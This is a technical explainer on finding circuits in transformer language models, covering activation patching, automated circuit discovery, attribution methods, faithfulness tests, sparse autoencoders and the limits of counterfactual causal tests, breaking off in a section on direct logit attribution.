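# Finding circuits in neural networks without counterfactual prompts or activation patching

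## Circuits and the standard ways of finding them

A circuit is the small part of a neural network that produces a given behaviour. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how the parts of a trained network turn its input into its output. Researchers usually find a circuit by running the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, swapping internal values between the two runs, and seeing how the output changes. A growing number of newer methods do without the second input, the swapping, or both. Nearly all the evidence on both old and new methods comes from transformer language models, the kind of network behind today's chatbots. Much of it comes from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards.

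### The transformer as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total, the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers, the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

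The working parts, or components, are attention heads and MLP (feedforward) layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. An attention head moves information between token positions. From the residual vector $x_i$ at each position $i$ it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor, its output at position $i$ is

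$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j),$$

where $j$ runs over position $i$ and the positions before it. Queries and keys settle where the head attends. Values and the output matrix $W_O$ settle what it carries over from there. An MLP layer works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. Before each component reads the stream, layer normalisation rescales the vector. That rescaling, the attention weights and the function inside the MLP are the only places where GPT-2 departs from plain linear algebra.

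Because the residual stream is a sum, one can draw the model as a directed graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, plus the embeddings at the start and the logits at the end. Each node's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so each node has an edge to every later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. Researchers can also use a finer graph, with a node for each neuron or each token position.

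In these terms, a circuit is a subgraph of components and connections claimed to produce a given behaviour. A task circuit is found by averaging over many prompts that pose the same task, while a per-prompt circuit accounts for the model's answer to one prompt. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) calls these "capability circuits" and "query circuits". Almost all the early work looked for task circuits, but some methods now trace circuits for single prompts, such as the one in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026).

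### Indirect object identification

The standard test case is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and found a circuit for it in GPT-2 Small. They generated prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

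The names come in two orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object (Mary) and B is the subject (John). "Mary and John ... John gave" followed by "Mary" is ABBA, and "John and Mary ... John gave" followed by "Mary" is BABA. The right answer and the position of the repeated subject are the same in both, but the repeated name matches the second opening name in ABBA and the first in BABA.

The study measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right next token minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 Small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a logit difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

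A simple procedure solves the task: list the names so far, strike out any that occurs twice, output what remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that carry out something close to this, and sorted them into seven classes. (Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.)

- Duplicate Token Heads are active at the second "John". They attend back to the first one and write that the name has already occurred, and where.
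- Previous Token Heads, 2.2 and 4.11, copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it.
- Induction Heads use that copy. They attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and so arrive at much the same information as the Duplicate Token Heads.
- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, are active at the last token. They attend to the second "John" and change the queries of the next class so that those heads attend less to "John".
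- Name Mover Heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend from the last token to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Negative Name Mover Heads, 10.7 and 11.10, do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to.
- Backup Name Mover Heads do little of this copying until someone removes the Name Movers, and then take it over.

The study left the MLP layers alone and looked only at attention.

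### Activation patching

Most of the evidence for a circuit of this kind comes from activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from a run on another prompt. Here is how it works on the IOI sentence.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", and store every activation. The logit difference favours "Mary".
2. Run it on a counterfactual prompt, also known as a corrupted prompt, in which the second "John" has become "Mary". The right answer is now "John", and the same logit difference comes out negative.
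3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the output of head 9.9 at the last token, with the value stored in step 1. Everything downstream recomputes from there.
4. Read off the logit difference. If it has moved back towards its clean value, the activation carried some of the information that separates the two prompts.

The procedure then repeats steps 3 and 4 for the next activation. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), GPT-2's average logit difference was 3.55 on clean prompts and fell to −3.55 when every head took its activation from the prompt with the subject's name swapped. A patch that raised the score from −3.55 to zero would have reversed half of that drop.

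Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a version that patches the whole residual stream at one layer and one position. In the early layers, only the second subject's position matters, because no other token differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, where the S-Inhibition Heads are, the effect jumps to the last token.

The procedure above is denoising: it puts clean values into a corrupted run and shows which activations suffice to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run and shows which activations the behaviour needs, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) sets out. For noising, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the effect of an activation $a$ on a metric $m$ as

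$$m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{corr}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where "do" means setting the value by hand.

The choice of counterfactual prompt determines which components patching can detect. When both prompts contain the same two names and the same grammar, a component that detects only that a name comes next has nearly the same activation in each, so patching misses it. Hanna and colleagues instead replaced the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones.

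Patching a head's output changes everything downstream of it, so you can't tell from a large effect which later component used the output. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which swaps a head's output only along the direct routes to a chosen receiver. They first recorded all activations on both prompts. Then they ran the original prompt with the sending head patched and every other head frozen at its original value, and recorded the input the receiver would get. In a final run, they gave the receiver that input and let the rest of the model compute normally. They started with the logits as the receiver and found the Name Movers. With the Name Movers' queries as the receiver, they found the S-Inhibition Heads. Continuing backwards, they found the heads that detect the repetition.

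Patching also gave them some idea of what the S-Inhibition Heads write. They patched in those heads' outputs from sentences that changed the identity of the repeated name, the position of its first occurrence, or both. The logit difference was close to $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where $S_{\text{pos}}$ stands for position and $S_{\text{tok}}$ for identity. Each variable is 1 when that information is original and −1 when it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. Position therefore affected the logit difference more than twice as much as identity. The position of the first "John" changes between ABBA and BABA, yet they averaged over both orders and reported one circuit for the task.

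### From single patches to automatic search

Done by hand, this took months of skilled attention per task, or at least a great many separate experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching part with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph $G$ as its candidate circuit $H$ and works from the output back to the input. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, gives the edge its value from the corrupted prompt, and checks how far the model's predictions have moved. It deletes the edge for good if

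$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H_{\text{new}}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over the prompts; $H_{\text{new}}$ is the candidate without the edge; and $\tau$ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68.

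ACDC needs a new forward pass for every edge it tests. Nanda's attribution patching replaces those passes with a linear estimate. If a patch makes a small change, its effect is roughly the size of the change times the gradient of the metric. A single backward pass gives all the gradients, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of patches. Nanda estimated that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times less computation this way.

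Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges, under the name edge attribution patching (EAP). In the notation of Hanna and colleagues, the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L(s).$$

The first factor is the difference between $u$'s output on the corrupted prompt and on the clean prompt $s$. The second is the gradient, on the clean run, of the loss $L$ with respect to the input of $v$; for IOI the loss is minus the logit difference. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge. One averages the scores over prompt pairs and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute values. (Nanda's original version runs the other way: it takes the gradient on the corrupted run and estimates the effect of patching clean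 values in.)

A gradient describes the model at one point only, and the standard remedy is older than language-model circuits. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The attribution to input dimension $i$ of a function $F$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

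A function that equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 afterwards has a gradient of zero at an input of 2. With a baseline of 0, gradient times difference therefore gives an attribution of zero, although the function rose from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives 1, the true change. In general, the attributions over all dimensions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that curved paths between the same two points preserve this property. The researcher chooses the baseline. For images a black picture is common, and for text a zero embedding or, in circuit work, the corrupted prompt.

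Hanna and colleagues combined the two ideas in EAP-IG. The path runs between the token embeddings $z'$ of the corrupted prompt and the embeddings $z$ of the clean one, and the score of an edge becomes

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big).$$

With $m = 1$, the sum has a single term, at the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues chose $m = 5$. Averaging along the path also allows KL divergence to be used as the loss. EAP cannot use it because the divergence between the clean run and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is zero. Marks and colleagues interpolate each component's activation instead of the embeddings, using 10 steps. This takes longer because nodes that feed one another need separate passes.

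EAP-IG has since become a common point of comparison, and Wu and Barez use it as their default scoring method. Besides gradient scores, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) lists another family of methods, which learn a mask over the edges by optimisation.

### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

The usual way to check a subgraph found by a search is to ablate everything outside it and see whether the model still shows the behaviour. Ablating a component means removing its contribution, and there are three common ways to do this. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts, which removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each template, to remove the repetition while keeping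 the grammar. Resampling ablation inserts the value from a run on another prompt, which is the same operation as noising. ACDC does this with every edge it deletes.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. Marks and colleagues define it as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the metric with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, $m(M)$ is the metric for the full model, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the metric with everything ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit. Hanna and colleagues use the same ratio with resampling ablation, so their zero point is the model's score on corrupted prompts. Wang and colleagues simply took the gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's. It was 0.46 out of 3.56, and they reported that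 the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness depends on the zero point. Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 3.10 where the full model has 3.56. If corruption leaves the two names equally likely, the zero point is about 0 and the circuit's faithfulness is 0.87. If corruption reverses the answer and the zero point is −3.55, the same circuit has a faithfulness of 0.94.

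A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough for the task. One of them alone passes the faithfulness test, but the model can still do the task when that circuit is ablated. Similarly, knocking out all the Name Movers in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensated.

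Completeness tests for this by measuring how fully the behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated. Marks and colleagues compute it as the faithfulness of the complement, everything in the model except $C$. Lower values are better, and *RelP* (2025) states that an ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. The IOI study used a stricter definition, in which a circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its components, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the full model leave nearly equal logit differences. A circuit of 26 heads has far too many subsets to check, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Both senses are unrelated to the "completeness" of integrated gradients, which refers to the summing property above.

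### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Heads and neurons are awkward units for explanation, since a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the reconstruction misses. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open model, giving each SAE 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. They treated features and error terms as nodes in the graph and scored them with the gradient methods above.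 Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject), while a circuit of raw neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half.

An SAE learns to reproduce the activation it receives, while a transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, again through a few active features. A model with transcoders in place of its MLPs is one kind of replacement model, a substitute on which the researcher traces the circuit. The advantage is that the path from one transcoder feature to another no longer passes through a dense layer of neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. Wu and Barez point out that a circuit found this way consists of the transcoder's nodes and edges rather than the original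 model's, and they give the expense of training such substitutes as one reason to trace inside the model itself.

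## What counterfactual prompts, patching and sparse autoencoders require

Standard methods can require a second prompt that matches the first, many runs of the model with altered activations, and, for circuits made of interpretable features, another trained network. Each of these solves a problem, so a method that omits one also loses some benefit.

### Counterfactual prompts

An activation carries several facts at once. On the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a model may represent that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that a location comes next. Setting an activation to zero disturbs all of these, so a lower score for "Rome" doesn't show which of them mattered. If researchers instead replace the activation with its value from a second prompt, they can change one fact and hold the others fixed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* lists three choices for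 this example. Researchers can use an Italian version of the sentence to find where the model stores the language, or "The Louvre is in" to find the components that deal with the landmark. They can also change "is in the city of" to "is in the country of" to find the components that decide which fact about the landmark to retrieve. Values from a real prompt also tend to keep the model's activations closer to normal than zeros do.

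The price is that someone has to choose the difference before the search begins, and components that don't respond to it go undetected. A patch between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", for example, misses anything that only registers a political leader. The same guide shows how far the choice matters for IOI. Take "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" as the clean prompt:

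| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching then traces |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Identity and position of the indirect object |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice gave | Whether a name is repeated at all |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie gave | All the components relevant to the task |

Makou and colleagues warn that switching between zero, mean and resampling ablation, which replace activations with different values, may change the circuit recovered for the same model and task. The sample of prompts may also change it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks and found that each variant's circuit stayed faithful on the other variant in only 43 pairs.

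The two prompts usually have to match token for token as well. Patching one position copies the activation at, say, the ninth token of one run into the ninth token of the other, which makes sense only if those tokens correspond. Researchers therefore restrict their data. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses only single-token names, and Rai and colleagues use only additions in which both operands and the result are single tokens.

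Some data already comes in pairs. For subject–verb agreement, "The athlete that the managers like" is paired with "The athletes that the managers like", and the verb changes from "does" to "do". *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which are networks trained to score answers by human preference. It takes its pairs from the preference data, where each prompt already has a preferred and a rejected answer.

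Open-ended prompts rarely have a suitable counterfactual. For example, in "Explain why the sky is blue", replacing "blue" with "green" makes the premise false, and replacing "sky" with "sea" calls for a different explanation. Neither change isolates the step from the question to the explanation. There is also no obvious wrong token to use in a logit difference, because an answer could begin in many ways. Requests for a poem or an email summary have the same problem. With a harmful request that the model refuses, changing the harmful word usually changes the topic too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, make the general point that researchers may not have the hypotheses needed to generate counterfactual pairs for many interesting behaviours.

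When no prompt pair exists, *reward-lens* uses zero ablation instead. One can also create a corrupted run automatically by adding random noise to the embeddings of the same prompt, but the noise must be strong enough. The patching guide cites evidence that at a noise level slightly below the original one, the model can still recover the right answer. The metric can be replaced with the logit of the right token alone, but a component that raises every name's logit then looks as if it specifically raises the right one.

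### Patching

Patching measures the effect of changing an activation. An activation may track the repeated name perfectly without anything downstream using it, which an intervention can reveal but a correlation cannot. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that neural networks suit such experiments unusually well. A researcher can set any value in a network and rerun it, whereas nobody can rerun a clinical trial on the same patient without the treatment.

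The clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every patch on the same prompt pair, but each patch needs its own pass, so testing every edge of GPT-2 Small once takes more than 32,000 passes per pair. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge et al., 2024) describes the computation patching requires as quadratic. Gradient methods such as EAP avoid most of this computation, but they only approximate the effects of patching.

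Patching may also put a model in a state that no input would produce. Mueller cites Nanda's example of two neurons whose activations always lie somewhere on a circle. Their mean is the centre of the circle, so mean ablation gives later layers a pair of values they have never received. Zero ablation has the same problem, and *reward-lens* treats it as out of distribution by construction. Resampling uses real values, but it combines one component's output from one prompt with everything else from another.

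### Self-repair

Another difficulty is that other components may change what they do in response to the intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that during factual recall, knocking out one attention layer caused another to compensate by increasing its effect. The Backup Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit are another example of this self-repair.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) studied self-repair beyond a single task, using the attention heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's own training data. For each head, the study compared the direct effect, which is what the head's output adds to a logit without passing through any other component, with the change in that logit after resampling ablation. If nothing compensated for the ablated head, the logit would fall by the full direct effect. For many heads in the later layers it fell by less, though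 the repair was imperfect and left a small, noticeable drop.

Defenders of patching rely on the part of a head's effect that backups don't restore. The patching guide cites *The Hydra Effect* for the estimate that backups restore a share of about 0.7. A head that adds 2 to the logit would then still show an effect of 0.6 when ablated, which is enough to notice. A head near the cut-off of an automatic search could more easily be missed. The share also varies, and in the IOI circuit the backups made up for nearly all of the loss of the Name Movers.

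*The Hydra Effect* also raises the question of whether the layer that acts in the intact model or the circuits that take over after its ablation are responsible for the output. To explain what the model did on one prompt, the layer seems the better answer, because the other circuits compensate only after the ablation.

### The subspace illusion

Whole heads and layers are coarse units, so some researchers patch only one direction inside an activation. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the projections onto $v$ of a component's activations on prompts $A$ and $B$. Patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

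$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v .$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find $v$ by using gradient descent to look for a direction along which patching changes the output in the desired way. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed even when the model does not use that direction to carry the information.

Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and computes its output as $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$. All the information passes through $h_3$. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the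 output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch looks like a complete success, but it worked because the variation in $h_1$ pushed $h_2$ to 2, when $h_2$ is 0 for every real input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They looked at the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had given this MLP no significant role. The patches came from prompts in which the two opening names had swapped places. Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, raising the logit difference by 8% instead of lowering it. Patching one direction found by DAS cut the logit difference by 46.7%. When they removed the part of that direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. The MLP has many such disconnected directions because the matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768 and so ignores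 at least three quarters of the dimensions.

They did not conclude that subspace patching is useless. A direction in the residual stream just after layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% once they had removed its disconnected part. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations will naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next matrix's output, and that finding such a direction in a patch is a discovery about distributed representations. They also applied the removal test to $h_3$, the sound direction in the toy network, and found that it kept only 20% of its effect, giving 1.8 where the full patch gives 5.

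That figure depends on Wu and colleagues having left the remaining part of the sound direction shorter than length 1. At full length, it gives an output of 5. But the remaining part of the illusory direction also gives 5 at full length, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the sound direction does. Either way, the test cannot identify the illusory direction in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between the two directions artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer swaps them. They reply that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix activations from different components.

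The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 result differently. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it failed to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that consistently moves the logit difference by half matters even if it doesn't change the answer alone. This seems to justify the metric, but it doesn't explain why one direction should have an effect that the whole layer lacks.

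*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses that comparison with the whole activation and finds that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than patching the full residual stream. A larger effect therefore does not prove an illusion. Looking for unusually large activations is not reliable either, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the whole difference between the two activations. Such a patch can activate a dormant pathway while staying within the natural scale.

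### Causes that patching misses

Mueller's objections concern the idea of causation behind all these tests. Patching treats a component as a cause if the output would have been different without it. This is the counterfactual theory of causation, and it can miss redundant causes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if one of them hadn't thrown, so the theory counts neither throw as a cause.

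The same thing can happen with two components $A$ and $B$ that each output 1 when they detect a repeated name and 0 otherwise. A third component computes their logical OR, $C = \min(1, A + B)$.

1. On the clean prompt, $A = B = 1$ and $C = 1$.
2. Noising $A$ alone gives $0 + 1$, so $C$ is still 1. Noising $B$ alone has the same result.
3. Noising both gives $C = 0$.

If $C$ is the logical OR of two components, noising them one at a time shows no effect, even though together they determine $C$ completely. Denoising detects both, because both are 0 on the corrupted prompt and restoring either one brings $C$ back to 1. For a logical AND, noising detects both components, but restoring only one of them leaves $C$ at 0.

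*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains what this means for circuit searches, most of which use noising. A greedy search such as ACDC removes whichever of the edges from $A$ and $B$ it tests first, because doing so leaves $C$ unchanged, and then has to keep the other. A linear estimate such as EAP can miss both, because the gradient of $C$ is zero where $A + B = 2$. A circuit needs only one edge from each OR to be fully faithful but all of them to be complete, so a faithfulness score can't show that edges are missing. Chen and colleagues therefore run both noising and denoising searches and compare the results. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find adds its contribution to the others.

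How often this happens in language models is less certain. Mueller separates simultaneous redundancy from preemption, where one cause keeps another from acting. If Suzy's rock breaks the target first, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the target had she missed. Backup heads are like Billy's rock, and researchers can find them by ablating the main head first. In 2024, Mueller had no confirmed case of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and noted that causes in networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Chen and colleagues have since reported that OR structures in language models typically link backup paths for the same function. This is evidence that the problem occurs in practice, though a backup path that acts only after damage would count as preemption.

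Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components for the sake of a small circuit, because models may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others. If they do, the same kinds would be missed every time.

### Dependence that does not carry along a path

The other objection is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. But the hiker's survival did not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived without it.

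Causal effects can also fail to be transitive in a network. Suppose $A$ raises $B$ by 1 and $B$ raises the output by 1, while $A$ also activates a component $D$ that lowers the output by 1. Ablating $A$ leaves the output unchanged, even though testing the links from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to the output separately would show an effect for each. Mueller cites two conditions that together would guarantee transitivity. Every path from $A$ to the output must go through $B$, and for every value $B$ can take, some value of $A$ must produce it. A neuron or head rarely meets these conditions, because many others feed the same target and many paths bypass it. Every path does go through the full residual stream, but it is too coarse to explain much.

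A method that keeps only components that affect the output will drop some that explain how an intermediate step arises. Mueller found an example in a circuit by Marks and colleagues for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M. Its feature for "the next item in a sequence" had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't show how the model built that feature. Mueller reran the search with the feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference. The new circuit included features for particular numbers, which fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. It also included features for citations, apparently because the sample of prompts contained many of them. Keeping every local dependence would make the graph too large to read, so Mueller recommends keeping some and using varied data to filter out the accidental ones.

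### What the defenders recommend

Mueller still considers counterfactual tests the most practical basis for interpretability, but proposes making them more varied by ablating components when they are active, activating them when they are not, and searching over sets of components where compute allows.

The patching guide gives similar advice in more detail. It treats noising and denoising as separate experiments that can't replace each other. For exploration, the guide recommends prompts that differ narrowly, so that effects are easy to interpret, and for confirmation, a wide range of prompts that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to handle. It also suggests checking several metrics and trusting the logit difference most. It suggests looking at the individual logits behind that difference too, because a patch that merely damages the model lowers the logit of a confident wrong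 answer and so looks like an improvement.

These are good solutions to the OR problem and to badly chosen corruptions, but most of them require more prompt pairs and more patched runs. They help little with behaviours that have no natural prompt pair. When some heads make the right answer less likely, a circuit that omits them can match the model's score while missing half of the helpful heads, a problem the guide describes as unsolved.

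### Sparse autoencoders

Counterfactual prompts and patching locate components but don't make them interpretable. Mueller notes that methods which need no prior hypothesis often produce graphs whose nodes nobody can interpret. An SAE provides nodes that are more likely to be interpretable, such as the number features in the Pythia example.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of computation. Mueller says this only has to be done once, because anyone can reuse an autoencoder after its release, but adds that it may stop working if the model is heavily fine-tuned, pruned or edited. Arora and colleagues point out that following a circuit through a model's training takes even more computation. Researchers also have to choose which parts of the model to train autoencoders on. For a small transformer that plays the board game Othello, He and colleagues used the outputs of the attention and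 MLP layers. They advised against using the neurons inside the MLPs, partly because this would have multiplied the number of parameters to train by roughly 4 to 16. Some features there could also lie in directions that have no effect on the layer's output, the same kind of direction that produces the subspace illusion.

Arora and colleagues, drawing on studies from 2023 to 2025, list several flaws that even a trained dictionary has. The reconstruction error has no interpretation, yet the circuit may need it as a node to stay faithful. Features can also split, so that one concept becomes several narrower features. A specific feature can also absorb a more general one, which then stays inactive where the specific feature has taken over its role. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for plural nouns and another for the word "parents", which has absorbed the plural feature's role on that word.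 On "The parents", only the "parents" feature would be active, so a circuit traced on that prompt would contain no plural feature, although the model chose "are" because the subject is plural.

The advantage of SAE features in producing smaller circuits is also now less clear. Marks and colleagues found that SAE features gave much smaller circuits than neurons did. Arora and colleagues attribute much of that gap to earlier work measuring the MLP's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. When they used the neurons themselves in Llama 3.1 8B, with a better attribution method, circuits for subject–verb agreement were about as small and as faithful as those built from SAE features. Small circuits aren't necessarily readable, though, and neurons still need labels.

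### Three separate requirements

Because these requirements are separate, a method can avoid one and still have the others. The table shows what five approaches need to find a circuit. It doesn't cover checking the circuit afterwards, which usually involves ablation whichever approach is used.

| Approach | Second prompt | Altered runs of the model | Trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Yes | Yes | No |
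| Zero or mean ablation of each component | No | Yes | No |
| EAP | Yes | No | No |
| He and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Arora and colleagues, on unpaired prompts | No | No | No |

A method with "No" in all three columns still makes counterfactual comparisons. Suppose a component reads the residual stream along a direction $w$. The stream $r$ is a sum of outputs $o_u$, one for each earlier component $u$, so after a single run one can take the stored values and compute

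$$w \cdot (r - o_u) = w \cdot r - w \cdot o_u .$$

The left side is what the component would have read if $u$ had written nothing. Mueller counts as counterfactual any activation that a component would not naturally take on the given input, so removing $u$'s output this way is counterfactual, as zero ablation is. But it needs no counterfactual prompt, and it changes only stored numbers, so no later component receives an unusual input or can compensate.

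For the same reason, the calculation cannot show what later components would have done if $u$ had really been missing. It also has the problem of redundant causes. In the OR example, removing $A$ from the stored sum leaves $\min(1, 1)$, so $C$ is still 1 and $A$ again appears to have done nothing.

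## Tracing contributions through a single forward pass

A transformer's residual stream is a sum, so one ordinary run is enough to calculate how much each component added to it. Some methods find circuits this way, by splitting an activation into parts that add up to it, keeping the large parts, and looking for what produced them. These methods all rely on the assumption that a component with a large contribution also has a large effect on the answer.

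### Direct logit attribution

The simplest of these methods, direct logit attribution, splits only the final step, where the model turns the last residual vector $r$ into logits. Let $o_u$ be the output of component $u$ at the last token, $w_t$ the unembedding vector of token $t$, and $\sigma$ the number by which the final layer normalisation divides the stream. Leaving aside centring and constant terms, the logit of $t$ is

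$$\frac{w_t \cdot r}{\sigma} = \sum_u \frac{w_t \cdot o_u}{\sigma},$$

and each term on the right is one component's contribution. Replacing $w_t$ with $w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$ gives contributions to the logit difference.

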